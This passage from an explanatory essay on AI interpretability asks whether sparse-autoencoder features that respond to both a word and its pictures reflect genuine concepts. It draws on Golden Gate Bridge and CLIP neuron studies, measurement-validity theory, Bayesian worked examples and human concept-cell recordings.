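# Does a feature that responds to both a word and its pictures represent a real concept?

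## What does it mean for a feature to respond to a word and to pictures?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In one of the field's best-known findings, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an internal signal in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The signal grows strong when the model processes the words "Golden Gate Bridge", and also when it processes a photograph of the bridge. One might conclude that the model has a concept of the bridge that underlies both its name and its appearance. Whether that follows depends on what the signal is, how words and photographs reach the place where researchers measured it, and what one means by a concept.

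### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer may produce thousands of them, so it is convenient to treat them as a single vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word only for coordinates that the layer's design singles out, typically by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. Some parts of a network have no neurons in this sense. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. To a first approximation, the design doesn't single out this vector's coordinates, because one could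 scramble them with a linear transformation, undo this in the weights that follow, and have the same model.

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, whose strength researchers take to indicate something about the input. The term has no settled definition, and Elhage and colleagues consider three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered but people have not. Elhage and colleagues tentatively prefer the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

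Researchers look for directions rather than reading individual neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but less often when their features rarely occur together. The number of almost perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so high-dimensional spaces have room for many features.

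Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since five directions cannot all line up with two axes. The architecture determines the axes and training determines the feature directions, so a single coordinate can mix several meaningful directions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the directions they had found with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of those directions, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons in its feed-forward layers as using learned directions.

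### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually find directions with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is called a latent and has a direction in the model's activation space. Templeton and colleagues call these units "features", but "latent" is safer because it leaves open whether the unit corresponds to anything in the model.

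The encoder computes how strongly each latent responds to an activation vector **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a latent is either off or positively active. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions **d**ᵢ, each in proportion to its strength, plus a constant vector **c**:

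$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity small:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which produces sparsity, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy.

Suppose a toy model's activations have two coordinates and the autoencoder has three latents: one for the bridge with direction (1, 0), one for dogs with direction (0, 1), and one for tax law with direction (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder weights equal these directions, and let the offsets and the constant be zero. A sentence about the bridge produces the activation (2, 0). The encoder gives the bridge latent a strength of 2 and the dog latent 0. The tax latent gets −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder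 returns 2 × (1, 0), a perfect reconstruction. Strengths of 2.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would rebuild the same vector equally well, but they add up to 4.4 instead of 2, so they incur a larger sparsity penalty than the bridge latent alone.

Both neurons in this toy model are polysemantic. A sentence about tax law produces (−1.2, −1.6), so the first neuron's value changes for both bridges and tax, and the second's for both dogs and tax. The model also shows interference. A sentence about the tax treatment of bridges, with both subjects at strength 2, produces (0.8, −1.6). The encoder assigns only 0.8 to each of the bridge and tax latents, so the reconstruction has the right direction but two fifths of the correct length.

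Now suppose a photograph of the bridge produces the activation (1.5, 0.3). The bridge latent comes on at 1.5 and the dog latent at 0.3. This doesn't require training the autoencoder on photographs, because the encoder applies the same fixed formula to every vector, whatever its source. But in this toy case every nonzero activation switches on at least one latent, so a photograph of something none of the three covers, such as a teapot, would still be described in terms of bridges, dogs and tax.

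Real autoencoders are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On an average token (a word or piece of a word), fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. That is a lot for so few active latents, but a sizeable part of what the model represents could still lie outside the latents.

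### Two kinds of vision-language model

A modality is a form of input, such as text or images, and a vision-language model takes both of these. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes such a model as learning "a *shared hidden representation of the world*", of which pictures and sentences are different projections. This is a fair statement of what designers hope for. Whether any particular unit inside a model belongs to such a shared representation has to be tested, and the answer depends partly on the architecture.

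OpenAI's CLIP matches images with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, both trained from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and a linear projection maps that vector into an embedding space shared by images and texts. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts the model to raise the similarity of true pairs and lower that of mismatched ones. The encoders influence each other only through these similarity scores, since the image encoder never receives text tokens and the text encoder never receives pixels.

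LLaVA answers questions about images in text, and its design is the simplest example of a type that has since become common. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna. The image encoder cuts a picture into square patches and produces a vector for each; a 336-pixel image in 14-pixel patches gives 24 × 24, or 576, of them. LLaVA multiplies each patch vector by a learned matrix W, which gives it the same length as the vectors that stand for words in the language model:

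$$\mathbf{H}_v = \mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{Z}_v$$

Z_v is the image encoder's output, and H_v is the resulting visual tokens. The language model then processes visual and word tokens in one sequence. Liu and colleagues first froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the image vectors would fit a language model that had learned from text alone. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images, keeping the image encoder frozen. LLaVA-1.5, the version that many interpretability studies use, replaces W with a small two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes.

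Two details of this design affect what a shared feature could mean. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, so captions had shaped its output before the language model received it. Also, a photograph of the bridge enters the language model as hundreds of vectors, while the bridge's name enters as a few tokens. Saying that a latent "responds to the photograph" is therefore shorthand for a pattern of activations across image patches, which researchers have to summarise by taking the highest value or an average.

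The basic layout persists in newer systems. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a vision encoder, a small merging network and a language model, but it also injects visual information from several layers of the encoder into several layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers three independent versions of this technique. With it, part of the information about a picture skips the language model's earliest layers. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards training on images and text together from the beginning. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown and Hoang (2026) note that most models still rely on a pretrained vision encoder, but some recent ones train the encoder from scratch with the language model or do without one.

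### Four comparisons called "multimodal"

Researchers have called features in all of these systems "multimodal", and the term covers four different experiments. The experiments differ in the form the word and the picture take as inputs, and in how much of the network processes both.

| Comparison | The word arrives as | The picture arrives as | Layers that process both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered word and picture, inside an image encoder | pixels | pixels | all layers up to the feature |
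| Text input and image, in a joint embedding space | tokens | pixels | none; only the final space is common |
| Text tokens and image tokens, inside a language model | tokens | vectors from image patches | the language model's layers, but not the vision encoder |
| Prose and drawings made of text characters, inside a language model | tokens | tokens | all layers up to the feature |

A rendered word is a word that appears as pixels in an image, such as a photographed street sign. The best-known feature that responds to both a rendered word and its pictures is the "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, which Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. According to OpenAI, it responds to pictures of spiders, to the written word "spider" when it appears in a picture, and to the superhero himself, whether in costume or drawn. This comparison involves one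 modality, because the written word is itself a picture and CLIP's text encoder plays no part. The test is still demanding in one respect, since the letters look nothing like a spider. But it requires the image encoder to have learned something about reading, and a neuron that combines a spider detector with a detector for the printed word would pass.

Joint embedding models process text and images with different networks. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the final embeddings of CLIP and three other models, using images and captions together. A shared layer cannot explain why a latent responds to both, but the training objective can, because it rewarded the two encoders for placing a picture and its caption close together. Such a latent shows that the training worked for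 that concept, which is less surprising than it first sounds. The agreement is also incomplete. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the space (the modality gap), and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) illustrates that a picture of a zebra and a caption about one may activate different latents (the modality split).

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is an example of comparing text tokens with image tokens inside a language model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison in an exploratory test on LLaVA-1.5. It took the top 1 per cent of active latents for pictures of an object class and for text about the same class, and found that the two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined. Studies of this type differ in the data used to train the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues used text alone, while *Line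 of Sight* (2025) used a mixture of image and text tokens. An autoencoder trained on text alone could not learn a latent to fit photographs, so any response to them reflects where the model itself places their activations. Training on a mixture lets the autoencoder find directions that matter only for images, but it also lets images influence which latents emerge.

A language model can read some drawings as text, without a vision encoder. A face can be drawn in ASCII art with slashes, underscores and @ signs, or in SVG, a language for describing graphics, with code that specifies circles and curves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes, in preliminary notes, a feature that responds to the eyes in both kinds of face and to prose about eyes in several languages. An @ on its own does not activate the feature. The lines above it must first establish the outline of a head, so the feature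 depends on the character's role in the drawing. But everything in this test is text, and a model can learn from its training data, without processing any images, that circles inside a larger yellow circle tend to be eyes. Whether a test involves vision depends on how the drawing is presented. *ASCIIEval*, a benchmark for ASCII art, gives models drawings either as text or as images.

A positive result in one of these experiments does not imply a positive result in another. The Spider-Man neuron is in a network that never receives text tokens, so its response to a word shown in an image is not evidence about the typed word. A feature that responds to eyes drawn in ASCII may not respond to a photograph of a face.

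### Three claims inside "real concept"

Someone who calls the Golden Gate Bridge feature a real concept may be making any of three claims.

The most obvious explanation is that the feature tracks the thing itself, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature that responded only to the string of letters, or to any red suspension bridge, would not fit that explanation. Association, where a feature responds to things that often occur together, is harder to rule out. According to OpenAI, CLIP has a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Both responses fit the neuron's label, "finance", but if it were labelled "piggy bank", the response to "$$$" would be a case of association. Whether a feature represents a concept therefore always depends on the proposed description, and testing that description requires unrelated and nearly related inputs as well as examples that match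 it.

A separate claim is that the feature belongs to the model and was not created by the method of analysis. This is almost trivially true of a CLIP neuron, which is part of the network whether or not anyone studies it, so only its label is open to dispute. For a latent, it is a serious question. Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their autoencoders from different random starting points and found that the commonly active latents stayed much the same, while rare and specific ones were liable to change drastically. A latent for one particular bridge is rare and specific, so it could change in the same way.

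The remaining claim is that the model uses the feature in the same way for words and pictures. A feature can be active without the model using it, so Templeton and colleagues ask separately whether the concept is reliably present when a feature is active and whether changing the feature's strength changes the model's behaviour accordingly. After finding a feature that responds to errors in computer code, they note that this response does not show that the feature affects the output. They test that by steering, which means setting the feature's strength artificially and watching what the model then writes. Steering on written prompts does not show how the model uses the feature for photographs. The *Circuits Updates* raise the related possibility that a feature that reliably recognises a smile may lack what the model needs to draw one.

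Some of these claims can be true when others are false. If a model represents the bridge's name and its appearance in two unconnected directions, an autoencoder with too few latents might use one latent for both. That latent would respond only to the bridge, in either form, but it would be a product of the autoencoder rather than part of the model. Alternatively, the model might have a single direction for both that its later layers use to answer written questions but not to describe photographs. The feature would then track the bridge and belong to the model without having the same causal role for text and images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that features can share a semantic label while their directions or causal roles differ. Conversely, a feature for tourism in San Francisco could belong to the model and affect its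 answers in the same way whether the prompt contained the bridge's name or its photograph, but it would not be a concept of the bridge.

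## Why might agreement across modalities be stronger evidence than text alone?

Suppose a latent is active on nearly every sentence that mentions a bridge and on almost no others. It could be tracking bridges themselves or only the words people use to write about them. Text can only present a bridge through words, so both kinds of latent can behave identically on every sentence in a sample. A photograph can show a bridge without those words, which is the main reason for testing latents with pictures.

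### What text leaves open

If a latent is active on text about bridges, there are at least four possible explanations. It may respond to spelling, in which case it should also be active on "Cambridge" and "abridged". It may respond to the token "bridge" whatever the word means, including the card game, a bridge loan and the bridge of a nose. It may respond to neighbouring words such as "suspension" and "toll", or to a broader topic. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for transit infrastructure whose strongest examples include a railway bridge, the underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, and an aqueduct. Anyone who tested it only on sentences about bridges would probably have labelled it "bridge".

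Well-chosen sentences can separate some of these explanations. Researchers can use a passage about the card game to check whether the token "bridge" is enough to activate the latent, and a sentence like "we drove across it at dawn" to check whether the token is necessary. But they usually label a latent from the passages that activate it most, which may not include either kind of example.

Some latents are plainly word detectors. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) looks for them by examining the 20 tokens that activate each latent most strongly. Its measures include how far the top activation exceeds the next one and how many of the 20 tokens are the same word, ignoring capitals. Its deliberately strict criteria pick out 1.48 per cent of the latents in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. This figure excludes latents that respond to a handful of words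 or to a stock phrase.

A latent can also seem to represent something abstract when it only responds to a word. Written-out reasoning often contains cue words such as "wait", which are rare in other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a latent can therefore separate reasoning from other text merely by responding to these cues. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a rubric meant to catch such cases. A judge sees ten passages that activate a latent strongly, and the latent counts as conceptual only if one meaning fits at least six of them and no rule about exact tokens, fixed phrases or syntax would work instead. This filter is sensible, but the judge still sees only text.

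### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers cannot inspect millions of latents by hand, so they have a language model read passages on which a latent is active and write an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where else the latent is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the automated interpretability score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores can be used to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

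They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at many layers of the Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary trained model with three randomised versions. The first was the model before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens as they enter the network), and the other replaced those too. They also built a control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, so "bridge" never entered the network in the same form twice.

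Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, generated explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder. A test called fuzzing then measured how well the model could use each explanation to predict whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a passage. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised was wider in the smallest models.

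The control's failure suggests why the randomised networks did so well. A network with random weights still receives the same vector each time the word "papers" occurs, and it transforms that vector in much the same way. Heap and colleagues give a simplified example in which a layer's input is D**z**, where **z** is a list of features, only a few of them active, and the matrix D gives each feature a direction. Multiplying by any matrix W, trained or not, gives WD**z**, a combination of the same few features along new directions. A sparse autoencoder can find those directions even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

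In two of their cases, the explanation described a meaning, but the latent responded to a string of letters. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, the strongest examples for one latent all contained the word "trainers", but they concerned tennis club staff, medical simulation equipment, and Asics shoes. Its explanation began with "nouns denoting people who train others". In a network with random weights and embeddings, another latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and in Tony Stark. Its explanation described people or entities with authority over something.

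Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised networks when they measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, and some latents were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the randomised networks, latents were mostly active on only one or a few tokens, and the more tokens a latent covered, the less accurate its explanation was. So text does contain evidence that separates the two kinds of network, but the average interpretability score captures little of it. The study covers one model family and one text dataset.

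Heap and colleagues tested only text, but their result suggests what pictures could add. A photograph of running shoes contains no "trainers" token. If the network's weights are random, only coincidence could make the latent for that token respond to the shoes and not to other photographs. A selective response to both would need some link between word and picture, which a network normally gets from training.

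### The argument from independent measures

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they can observe a trait such as honesty only through tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that any test score depends on both the trait and the method. Two questionnaires may agree because both measure honesty, or because some people describe themselves flatteringly on every questionnaire.

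Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validation is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validation is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different traits. They also distinguished reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, from validity, which is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. They placed the two on a continuum, since independence is a matter of degree. Testing a bridge latent on another sentence about bridges is close to the reliability end, and testing it on a photograph is much further toward validity.

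Two studies show how misleading a single method can be. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on several traits, and their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, and the honesty ratings at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The method evidently accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings. In an experiment on animals' drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure correlated with itself on retesting.

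Applying this to a latent requires at least two concepts and two modalities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a "bridge" latent responds to 90 per cent of sentences about bridges and 5 per cent of sentences about ferries, but to 60 per cent of photographs of bridges and 55 per cent of photographs of ferries. The similar rates for photographs suggest that the latent's response to images has little to do with bridges, and perhaps more to do with water or with photographs in general. Without the ferry photographs, the bridge photographs would have seemed to confirm that the latent was specific to bridges, as the sentences suggested.

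Campbell and Fiske considered two clearly distinct methods enough to show convergence, but testing for discrimination has no natural end, because one can only show that a measure differs from the particular alternatives tested. A latent that doesn't respond to ferries might still respond to viaducts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these criteria to 56 AI benchmarks by testing whether benchmarks that supposedly measure the same concept rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts do.

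The philosopher William Wimsatt developed this idea into a general account of how people distinguish real things from artefacts. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. In one of his examples, a table's edges seem to be in roughly the same place whether one looks at them or touches them, and few illusions could affect both senses so consistently. He suggests that seventeenth-century philosophers had a similar reason for treating shape and size as properties of objects, and colour and taste as partly products of the observer. People can detect shape by sight and touch, but colour only by sight.

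The advantage of independent methods is easy to quantify. If each of *m* methods has a probability *p* of error and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them fail is

$$p^m$$

If two independent tests would each wrongly pass a word detector one time in ten, both would pass it one time in a hundred. But if the tests always go wrong for the same reason, both will pass it one time in ten, and the second test adds no evidence. Wimsatt regards undetected dependence of this kind as the most striking way robustness arguments fail.

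Sight and touch are an imperfect analogy for text and images in a neural network. A person sees and feels a table through separate channels, whereas LLaVA converts image vectors to suit its language model and passes both text and images through that model. If a photograph of a bridge produces vectors close to those for the word "bridge", a latent that only detects the word could respond to the photograph too. A response to the photograph is therefore stronger evidence of a concept when a word detector would be unlikely to respond to it.

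### A worked example

Bayes' rule makes this dependence explicit. Let C be the hypothesis that a latent tracks the concept of a bridge, W the hypothesis that it detects the word, and E the observed response to a picture. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid W)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis explains the evidence than the other. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher has seen the latent's activity on text and thinks it is four times as likely to detect a word as to represent a concept. The prior odds of a concept are then 1 to 4, or a probability of 20 per cent.

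| Observation | Probability if concept | Probability if word detector | Likelihood ratio | Probability of concept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to another sentence containing "bridge" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| Response to a picture of a bridge | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 88% |
| Response to a picture, when many test pictures contain the written word | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43% |

More sentences, even a hundred, wouldn't change the odds, because both hypotheses make the response equally likely. A response to the picture multiplies the odds of a concept by 30, from 1:4 to 30:4, which raises its probability to about 88 per cent. This evidence is strong mostly because a word detector would respond to the picture with a probability of only 0.02. The test is informative even if a concept latent doesn't respond to every picture, as long as a word detector hardly ever responds to one.

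This evidence is fragile. In the last row, many of the test pictures contain the written word, so a word detector can respond to the writing, and its probability of responding to the pictures rises to 0.2. The likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the probability of a concept to about 43 per cent. A researcher who knows about the writing should now consider a word detector the more likely explanation, even though the latent has behaved in exactly the same way.

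The example also leaves out latents that respond to a topic or an association. Suppose the prior odds of a concept, a word detector and a topic such as "travel in San Francisco" are instead 1:3:1, and that a topic latent is as likely as a concept latent to respond to the picture. With the original response rates, a response to the picture then makes the probability of the concept and of the topic about 48 per cent each. The response nearly rules out the word detector but doesn't help distinguish the concept from the topic. That requires discriminant tests, such as photographs of San Francisco that don't show the bridge.

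### When the measures share an error

Scientists sometimes overestimate how independent their evidence is. Wimsatt describes a case from evolutionary biology, where by the late 1970s theorists had produced a dozen mathematical models of group selection, in which groups rather than individuals compete. Nearly all the models implied that group selection would rarely matter in nature. The biologist Michael Wade then experimented with flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection even when the two acted in opposite directions. Wade also examined the twelve models and found five unrealistic assumptions that many of them shared. Each model relied on at least three of the five, and each assumption independently biased the result against group selection. The models' agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent results would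 have been.

It seems natural to conclude that more varied evidence always confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it turns out to have exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled an instrument that is either fully reliable or gives random answers. They compared two positive reports from one such instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. Let *r* be the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* the probability that a random answer is positive. When both reports concern the same testable claim, two reports from a single instrument provide more support if

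$$(1-a)(1-r)>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1, for example, two positive reports from the same instrument multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 26, but one from each of two instruments multiplies them by only about 12. An instrument giving random answers would seldom give two positive reports in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works. With two instruments, each report is weaker evidence that the other instrument is reliable.

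This depends on unreliable instruments giving random answers. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) instead assumed that an unreliable instrument always errs in the same direction. A second positive report from the same instrument then adds nothing. With the same values of *r* and *a*, two positive reports from one instrument multiply the odds by only 3.5, while one from each of two independent instruments still multiplies them by about 12.

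Claveau's assumption seems closer to the situation with neural networks. A latent that responds to printed words does so systematically and will tend to respond to one labelled photograph after another, so a long run of successes doesn't protect against the error. In the worked example, a second response at the original rates would appear to multiply the odds by another 30 and take the probability of a concept above 99 per cent. That calculation is valid only if the pictures are independent given each hypothesis. If the photographs all come from the same collection of captioned tourist images, they may well share whatever produced the first response.

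Even with systematic bias, the variety-of-evidence thesis has some exceptions. Claveau found that when sources are partly independent, making them more independent can weaken the evidence. Claveau and Grenier report in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this happened in his model only if the sources were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. Landes (2021), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, attributes Claveau's counterexamples to a faulty measure of independence and shows that they disappear under a different one. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses a model in which reliable instruments can make occasional random errors and biased ones can be not perfectly consistent, and finds that the thesis still fails, but in considerably fewer cases.

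Claveau and Grenier give a more troubling exception, in which the same source reports on two different consequences of a hypothesis. In their example, the source has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable and the hypothesis starts at 50 per cent. Each consequence has a one-in-three chance of holding if the hypothesis is true, and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. A positive report on the first consequence raises the hypothesis to 79 per cent, but a positive report on the second lowers it to 67 per cent. Both consequences are unlikely to hold together even if the hypothesis is true, so the second report makes it more likely that the source gives positive reports whatever the facts are.

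Something similar could happen with latents. Many genuine concept latents might fail a given picture test, and few word detectors would pass it, so a response is fairly improbable on either hypothesis. If one latent appears to respond selectively to a long list of unlikely picture types, a researcher has reason to suspect the procedure as well as to think the latent represents a concept. The procedure might, for example, count a latent as responding if it is active on any one of several hundred image patches. Varied evidence still provides stronger support in most of the cases these philosophers model. But it is hard to judge how strong that support is from the number of pictures or modalities without also knowing which errors they have in common.

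### What a failed test shows

In the worked example, a latent's failure to respond to the picture is some evidence that it is a word detector. The probability of no response is 0.4 for a concept and 0.98 for a word detector, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.41 and the probability of a concept falls from 20 to 9 per cent. This divides the odds of a concept by about two and a half, a much smaller change than the 30-fold increase a response would produce.

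For some concepts, a latent's failure to respond to a picture means even less. Deception has no standard picture, and a photograph of two people shaking hands may show a fraud or an honest agreement with no visible difference. The word "however" marks a contrast between statements, which is hard to imagine in a photograph. Suppose that a latent for deception would respond to a chosen picture 5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a word detector. A failure would then lower the probability that the latent represents the concept only from 20 per cent to about 19.5 per cent. If researchers accepted only latents that passed a picture test, they would keep those for bridges, dogs and famous faces, but discard those for much of what people use language to think about.

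A latent could also pick out a real property of images, and matter to the model's behaviour, without responding to any short piece of text. For example, a vision-language model may have a latent for a particular mottled texture, or for the way light falls through a certain kind of blind, for which no language has a common word. A long description might activate the latent, but if it didn't, the description could be inadequate.

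Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for why two methods might fail to agree: neither measures the trait adequately, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. All three can apply to latents. A researcher may have chosen both unrepresentative sentences and unrepresentative photographs. The sentences may be a good test of deception while the photographs are not. Or the model may represent a bridge's name and its appearance separately, with no single "bridge" feature to find. The third explanation would be a substantive finding about the model, but one failed test can't establish it. An autoencoder might also have split one representation between two latents, so that the latent under test missed the pictures while another responded to them.

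A latent's failure to respond to pictures is most informative when responding should have been easy. If a latent labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't respond to hundreds of clear photographs of the bridge, and other latents in the same model do respond to photographs of their subjects, the label is probably too broad. The latent might still be a real part of the model and important for processing text, because the failure is mainly evidence against the claim that it tracks the bridge in every form.

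### Can another language replace the picture?

Translations could replace pictures for the many concepts that are hard to depict. "However" and "deception" have reasonable equivalents in most languages, and a language model can process these translations without a vision encoder. Templeton and colleagues describe many of their latents as both multilingual and multimodal, and the eye feature in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* was also multilingual.

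Agreement between languages is good evidence that a latent isn't just responding to spelling. English "bridge" and Japanese 橋 have no characters in common, so a latent that responds selectively to both must be doing more than matching a particular string. The evidence is weaker when the spelling is shared. "Taxi" looks the same in English, French and German, and writers in many languages leave names such as "Golden Gate Bridge" untranslated. The best comparisons therefore use different scripts and avoid borrowed words and names.

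Translations do less to rule out the other explanations. A Japanese article about a bridge is likely to mention rivers, traffic and tolls, just as an English one does, so a latent for the topic would respond to both. Photographs have a similar problem, because bridges tend to appear with water, but a photographer can sometimes leave the water out. The training text may also connect the words directly, through dictionaries, bilingual web pages and language lessons, so a latent could respond to a set of equivalent words and to nothing else about bridges. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum, a translation is further from the original sentence than another English sentence is, but usually closer than a photograph.

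Agreement between languages also doesn't establish that the model uses a latent in the same way in each. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with latents that are active when a model is about to translate. They searched for such latents in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, using four settings that varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instructions among English, Chinese and Japanese. In each model, 22 latents appeared in all four settings. They then doubled each latent's activity, or set it to zero, and measured the change in translation quality on 862 examples not used in the search.

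Only one latent in each model consistently had the expected effect, improving translations when amplified and harming them when removed. The effects of the other 21 were mostly small or changed direction between settings. Nguyen and colleagues then tested the two successful latents on 23 combinations of languages, some of which did not involve English. The Gemma 2 latent improved translation quality in all 23. The Gemma 3 latent did so in 22, although the improvement was statistically significant in only 18.

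All 22 latents in each model had passed a demanding test of recurrence, so anyone relying on recurrence alone would have greatly overestimated how many controlled translation. These latents concern a task, and the proportion might well be different for concepts of things, such as a bridge. The latents that recurred without affecting translation quality may also have a function the experiment didn't measure. But agreement between a word and a picture is also a form of recurrence, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the feature either.

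## What did recordings from single human neurons establish?

Neuroscientists compared responses to words and pictures in human brains well before anyone did so in artificial networks. They found neurons that respond to photographs of a particular person, drawings of them and their name, and came to call these neurons concept cells. They are the best-known precedent for treating a response to both words and pictures as a sign of a concept, but later experiments showed that such a cell can quickly start responding to something else.

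### The Halle Berry unit

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures started, choosing the locations solely for medical reasons. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the firing of nearby neurons. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming long-term memories.

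Each session began with a screening, in which the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made neurons fire, then prepared three to eight different views of the person, landmark, animal or object in each of those pictures. In a test session, the patient saw about 89 pictures, six times each, for one second at a time. A neuron counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and more than five standard deviations above the baseline average.

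The wires picked up 993 units. Of these, 343 were probably single neurons. The other 650 were "multi-units", which mix the spikes of several neurons that the researchers could not tell apart. Only 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures on average.

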